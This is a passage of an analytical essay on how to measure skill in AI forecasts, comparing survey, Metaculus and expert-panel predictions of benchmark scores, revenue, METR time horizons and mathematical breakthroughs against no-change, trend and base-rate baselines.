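| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score | Skill score, updated start |
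|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 0.40 |
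| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 | |

The updated values matter most for SWE-bench Verified. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%. A no-change forecast from the new score misses by 9.2 points instead of 25.9, compared with 7.1 for the median forecast. The organisers added the o3 scores to the survey several weeks after it opened, and some respondents still reasoned from 55%, so the fair baseline differs between respondents.

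The o3 announcement also makes the FrontierMath forecast look better than it was. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled in the overall median of 40%.

One question can dominate an average skill score. The median forecast beat no-change on six of the seven questions, but the average score is −0.03 because of the seventh, public concern. The forecast for that question was off by only 1.4 percentage points, but concern barely changed during the year, so no-change was off by 0.25 points. The public-concern score also depends on the starting period, and drops to −6.9 if the starting value is the average from March to December 2024 (0.45%).

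Some outcomes are also less certain than they look. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 24.5% and the 72.6% come from different tests. Epoch AI at first put the OSWorld outcome at 66.3%, which would have given a skill score of 0.85 instead of 0.74. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of its seven tasks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, and a forecast of no change would have scored 1, so the skill score against no change is 0.74. Against a constant 50% forecast, it is −0.03. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended, so the question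 about it can't be scored.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The 81% is weak evidence of good calibration, because more than a hundred people were forecasting the same five outcomes, and one more surprise like Cybench would have changed that figure a lot.

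### Is there a fairer rival?

Any forecast of improvement on Cybench, OSWorld or SWE-bench Verified would have beaten the original no-change baseline. Even a forecast of 100% on Cybench would have missed by 18 points, compared with 47 for no-change. A skill score above zero on these questions shows only that the forecaster expected AI to improve.

Trend extrapolation would be a better test, but it needs earlier scores, and these benchmarks were too new to have many. FrontierMath, for example, was about a month old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and a straight line through those two points passes 100% in less than four months. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was not unreasonable, but the crowd's forecast of 40% was much more accurate.

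Another simple rule needs no history. It assumes that AI will close half of the gap between the current best score and 100% within a year:

| Benchmark | Rule's forecast | Rule's error (points) | Median forecast's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.5% | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 67.5% | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld | 62.3% | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 51.0% | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 9.6 | 10.1 |

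The rule is more accurate than the forecasters on three of the four benchmarks and slightly more accurate on average. If the rule starts from the o3 scores instead, its average error rises to 12.8 points and the forecasters beat it, with a skill score of 0.21.

Nobody chose this rule beforehand, and the choice of one half benefits from hindsight. If the rule instead closed a third of the gap, its average error from the original starting values would be 16.3 points, and the forecasters would have a skill score of 0.38. So a plausible naive rule can roughly tie with the crowd or clearly lose to it, depending on the fraction used, and four benchmarks in one year are too few to determine that fraction.

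Revenue has a more natural trend to use as a baseline. Many respondents wrote that they expected it to double or triple in a year. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Doubling that gives $12.8 billion and tripling it gives $19.2 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion has a skill score of 0.18 against doubling and −0.29 against tripling. Revenue grew almost fivefold to $30.4 billion, far above the forecast and both baselines.

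Epoch AI suspects that forecasters went wrong on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because they did not extrapolate from past results. Some of those who explained their forecasts reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of AI hacking.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has hosted questions about AI benchmarks for years, and its final forecasts are often very close to the outcome. Barnett (2021) opened a question in December 2021 on the best score AI would reach on MATH before 2025. The community forecast on the resolved question is 0.95, and the result was 0.948. The latest estimate from 22 forecasters on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, 1.7 points above the outcome.

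Neither result is good evidence of skill. Forecasters can update until a question closes, so a late forecast may reflect an already published score. If 0.948 was public when the last forecasts on MATH came in, a no-change forecast from the same day would have been exactly right. The 2022 forecast is the one to examine, because the superforecasters in the tournament then gave this outcome less than a 10% chance. A fair test would compare each Metaculus forecast with the best score published by that day and with a trend calculated from the scores up to then.

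Some questions are too easy to show skill. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and no AI system solved one in time. Their Brier score was 0.0001, and a no-change forecast scored 0.

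The annual State of AI Report has a longer public record, with 78 predictions since 2018, 69 of them graded. The report grades its own predictions and publishes a justification for each verdict. One of its two accuracy figures gives half credit when, for example, a prediction got the trend right but the size wrong. But a hit rate alone, like Finley's 96.6%, doesn't show skill.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

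The Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger and more systematic exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The panel (LEAP) scores probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, forecasters give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The score for the median is proportional to its absolute error. The 25% value is penalised three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount, which keeps the score proper.

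Most of LEAP's questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040. AI systems reached the panel's forecasts early on the first near-term questions. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

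A reader of that article adds in a comment that the test had only 15 hard problems. The best models had each solved one of them, or 7%, when the institute asked the question, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast therefore missed by at least 19 points and a forecast of no change by at least 27, so the skill score is at most 0.28. Any further progress before the end of 2026 will lower it. By the time of the survey, the models had together solved three different problems, so the rise from one to five overstates how much AI as a whole had improved.

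In spring 2026 LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three medians will therefore beat a forecast that the figure would stay at 1.5 hours, but a forecast that extends the past trend is harder to beat.

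### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 20 November 2026, about 14 months later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

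The 2027 question will nevertheless almost certainly resolve "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and at least two years to have passed since publication, so a proof released in November 2026 can't qualify by the end of 2027.

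The median expert will then get a Brier score of 0.01, and someone who thought AI useless for mathematics and answered 0% will get a perfect score. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, answered 2% because of the two-year rule. Other forecasters wrote in their LEAP explanations that they gave low numbers because they thought current AI could not have the necessary original ideas. Only Mayland's reason was correct, but Brier scores don't take reasons into account.

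Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. If the Clay Institute recognises the proof by the end of 2030, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36 and the median expert's about 0.64. If it doesn't, Mayland's will be 0.16 and the median expert's 0.04. The institute may not do so in time, since it awarded its only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after the proof was published.

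A simple base rate gives nearly the same answers as the experts for the first two dates. One solution in the 25 years since 2000 is a rate of 0.04 a year, and if solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t):

| Deadline | Base rate of any solution | Median expert, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| End of 2030 | 19% | 20% |
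| End of 2040 | 46% | 60% |

Mayland prefers a lower rate, because the problems had been open for about a century on average. But the list includes only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not have contained a success. The rate since 2000 is the better baseline, although it rests on one event. It is also too high for the question the experts answered, since it counts solutions found without AI and ignores the two-year wait. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 closely match this rate, perhaps by coincidence, so the two will score about the same on those dates, whatever the Clay Institute decides.

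Two Metaculus questions on the same subject have different conditions. One, posted by isinlor (2020), is whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem, and forecasters put the chance at 38%. The other, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. That could count as AI solving the problem but not as AI working independently, so the proof may make the first forecast look too low without resolving the second question.

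### Few questions and one shared cause

All the questions about AI ability in these exercises depend heavily on how fast the leading models improved between 2022 and 2026. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated. If forecasters' errors on any two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five together would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent questions.

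A forecaster who was simply optimistic about AI would therefore have looked skilful in the 2022 tournament and on LEAP's programming question. The 2025 survey is a partial check on whether optimism alone improves accuracy. Raising the median forecast by ten points on each of the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have reduced its average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 also forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

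The median forecast in 2025 may have been about right because forecasters learned from their earlier underestimates, or because 2025 happened to match what an optimistic group expected. One year of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The fivefold growth in revenue suggests that even this group was too cautious about demand for AI.

AI Digest has run the survey again for 2026. A second year of outcomes would test the rule that closes half of the gap to 100% on results that could not have influenced its design. The comparison would be fairer still if organisers published each quantity's value a year before the survey alongside its latest value, so that anyone could calculate a trend without knowing the result.

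## Which AI questions can be tested for skill?

A forecaster can show skill on AI questions only where four conditions hold:

- The question repeats, so that luck averages out.
- It resolves soon enough for someone to score the forecasts and for forecasters to learn from the scores.
- A naive baseline exists, which takes either a record of past values or a set of comparable cases.
- The outcomes don't all depend on one cause.

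Forecasts of tomorrow's temperature meet all four. Most questions about AI fail at least one:

| Kind of question | Repeats? | Resolves soon? | Naive baseline? | Separate causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Every quarter | Within months | Past growth rate | Partly, but there are few sellers |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, on tests that don't last long | Within a year | Weak, because new tests have no trend yet | No, scores rise together |
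| Task time horizons | With each leading model | Within months | Constant doubling time | No, it is a single series |
| Revenue and adoption | Every quarter | Within months | Past growth rate or latest survey | Partly, since countries and industries differ |
| Releases and laws | Often | Within a year | Base rate of similar releases or bills | Mostly |
| One-off breakthroughs | No | Rarely | Very rough base rate | Partly |
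| Dates for human-level AI | No | In years or decades | None agreed | No |
| Catastrophe | No | In decades, if anyone is left to score it | None beyond "it hasn't happened" | No |

Organisers can't make up for a shared cause of forecasters' errors by asking more questions at once. If errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand benchmarks give only about as much information as two independent questions, and the only way to learn more is to wait for results from more years.

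Questions about releases and laws come closest to meeting all four conditions. Suppose a company has released six major models in the past 24 months. If releases come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three months is 1 − e^(−3/4), or 53%. A forecaster who follows the company's habits and leaks may beat this baseline. Asking the question every quarter about twenty companies gives an organiser 80 questions a year. They aren't fully independent, because companies hurry to respond to their rivals' releases. Bills in different parliaments are less closely linked. But even skilful forecasts of releases and laws are of little help in judging how capable AI will become.

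Some questions about breakthroughs can also be asked repeatedly. An organiser could list 200 open problems in mathematics and ask every January how many AI will solve that year, with the previous year's total as the baseline.

### How errors grow when a trend continues

For chips, revenue and time horizons, the natural baseline is trend extrapolation. Its errors follow a simple formula if the logarithm of the quantity is a random walk with drift, meaning that each step adds a constant average change, called the drift, and a random shock with variance s². On the log scale, every doubling adds the same amount.

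A forecaster who has seen m steps estimates the drift as the average change over those steps, and forecasts t steps ahead by adding t times that average to the latest value. The t future shocks pile up and contribute s²t to the variance of the error. The estimated drift has a variance of s²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies it by t, it contributes s²t²/m. Together:

error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

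The two parts of the variance are equal when t equals m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, most of the variance therefore comes from misjudging the trend. With five observed steps, the variance is 1.2s² one step ahead, 10s² five steps ahead and 100s² twenty steps ahead.

A no-change forecast has the same error from random shocks as trend extrapolation, but it also misses the whole drift. Its average squared error at a lead time of t years is s²t plus the squared drift times t², where s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Trend extrapolation from m years of data has a lower average squared error at every lead time if the drift is larger than s/√m. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year over 33 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. If those are the true values, trend extrapolation has a skill score against no-change of 0.29 one year ahead and 0.76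 ten years ahead. The score rises with lead time, unlike in weather forecasting, because the error of the no-change forecast grows faster than the error of the trend forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. Starting from past years, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

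The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good years for cost changes tend to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond added a number for how strongly neighbouring shocks are linked, and the predicted errors then matched at almost every lead time. But they chose its value, 0.63, to fit those same errors, and the test rejected the value of about 0.25 suggested by the individual series. The formula therefore successfully predicted how the errors grow, but the match in their size comes partly from fitting.

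The test also favored trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. But forecasts improved as the number of past years used rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that most of the trends were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond offer the method as a simple benchmark for other technology forecasts, and AI forecasts need a similar benchmark.

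### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR publishes the best-known trend in AI ability. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and hacking tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

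The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimated at the time that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend rule's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. It still has a skill score of 0.41 against a no-change forecast of one hour if errors are measured in hours, and 0.83 if they are measured in doublings.

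Part of the miss comes from a change of pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Starting from one hour in March 2025, these rates lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the long-run rate | 7 hours |
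| 185 days, the rate in 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days, the rate in early to mid-2025 | 23 hours |

Nobody could have used the last rate in March 2025. A forecaster who estimates the drift from recent data alone detects a change of pace sooner. But using less data (a smaller m) increases the t²/m part of the error, so the forecaster will also react to changes that turn out to be noise.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the drift. If that held for time horizons, the formula and six years of data would give a 68% range of about 2 to 28 hours for November 2026, which just includes METR's figure of 27 hours. The calculation is rough, because the relation comes mostly from the costs of chemicals, and every technology in the sample improved more slowly than time horizons did. But it suggests that the sensible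 baseline was a very wide range around 7 hours, and that one result of 27 hours is weak evidence that the trend had changed.

The evidence that the growth rate changed comes from the whole series. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

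Growth in AI chip sales slowed instead. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate to mid-2026 would have expected quarterly sales to grow 88-fold in two and a half years, but they grew about tenfold. Forecasters therefore can't fix trend extrapolation by always expecting technology to speed up. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

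Shipments from single suppliers are less steady than the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### When the test changes

METR has also had to replace the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, a problem that chip sales mostly don't have. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which changed somewhat. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The November figures come from another new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks.

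*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours and the past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. In February METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. In March Cotra, who had joined METR, concluded that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

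METR's November figure was 27 hours, so the January forecast appears to have been good and the correction bad. But the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, in which case 27 hours on the new tasks may correspond to 100 on the old ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires time horizons for the same models on both sets of tasks. The estimate that prompted the correction was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

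Even without new tasks, equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can distort a trend fitted to the early years, but it can't explain the acceleration since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

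Questions about the rate of growth may be safer than questions about the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

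Skill at forecasting METR's figure also may not carry over to forecasting how well AI performs at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google measure on their own employees' tasks. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. (The similarity to METR's 27 hours is a coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50% reliability.) That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at 12 minutes. As Naam notes, some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, but this seems unlikely to explain most of a 133-fold difference.

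AI may improve unusually fast on the questions that are easiest to score. When a computer can check the answers to a task, an organiser can resolve questions about it within days, and an AI company can train a model on it by trial and error. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November tests included some of these harder-to-check tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. A good forecasting record on benchmark questions therefore covers the part of AI progress that is moving fastest.

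### Benchmarks that last eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

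In March there were no earlier scores from which to extrapolate a trend, so only a no-change forecast was available, and it missed by 78 points. A forecaster who said 20% would have missed by 59 points and earned a skill score of 0.43. The rule of closing half the gap to 100% in a year, which did well on the 2025 survey's benchmarks, would have given 38% after eight months. By November there were enough scores to extrapolate a trend, but the score could rise by at most 21 more points.

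The wording of the question also matters. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The question "Will any model pass 90% by the end of November?" would resolve yes or no depending on which setup the organiser had named in advance.

Farmer and Lafond faced a similar difficulty because many of their cost series were only 10 to 20 years long, so they assumed that all the technologies follow the same kind of process and pooled the errors. Organisers of AI tournaments could do something similar by recording how long the best score on each new benchmark took to pass 50%. If 12 of the last 20 benchmarks passed 50% within a year, the base rate for the next one is 60%. The organisers would need a rule for which benchmarks to include, because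 tests that models never learned to solve, or solved at once, are easier to forget.

### Can a good short-run record vouch for distant forecasts?

Pooling doesn't help with a question that resolves once, decades from now. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another at 10%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 98.8% as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Someone who initially gave each forecast a 50% chance of being right would, after those ten years, give the second 49.7%.

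Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored yet, so the usual approach is to judge the forecaster instead. Some people are consistently more accurate than others on questions that resolve within a year. Some of the habits that make them better, such as starting from base rates and changing their minds when the evidence changes, should help with any question. So if accurate forecasters put a distant risk at 1% and inaccurate ones put it at 10%, it makes sense to lean towards 1%.

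The Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, then compared their accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Even if accuracy on resolved questions is a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts, it doesn't help here, because the more accurate forecasters did not tend toward higher or lower estimates of risk.

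Supporters of the argument can reply that the test was weak. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and many of their outcomes shared causes, so luck accounts for some of the variation in measured accuracy. If only a quarter of that variation reflected lasting ability, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The standard error with 169 participants is about 0.08, and larger if some skipped questions, so the test could easily have missed a real correlation of that size. The participants were also very similar. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant.

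Sceptics have a stronger objection, which would hold even with better data. Short-term questions usually reward people who expect little to change. Such people also tend to give low estimates of catastrophe, so if accurate forecasters had turned out to be less worried, it might have shown only that no catastrophe had happened since 2022. Short-term questions also may not test what people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ mainly on how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI, so two such people could make identical forecasts for every benchmark for years and still disagree about when it will arrive.

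In the 25-year political forecasts, specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This suggests that any accuracy that carries over to new questions comes more from knowledge of the subject than from general skill. A fairer version of the argument would therefore weight people by their record on AI questions alone. That leaves even fewer resolved questions, and nearly all of their outcomes had the same cause.

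The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who were accurate two or three years ahead are also accurate five to eight years ahead, which must be true for the argument to extend to 2100. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, a difference too small to matter. If he has, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will have been badly wrong.
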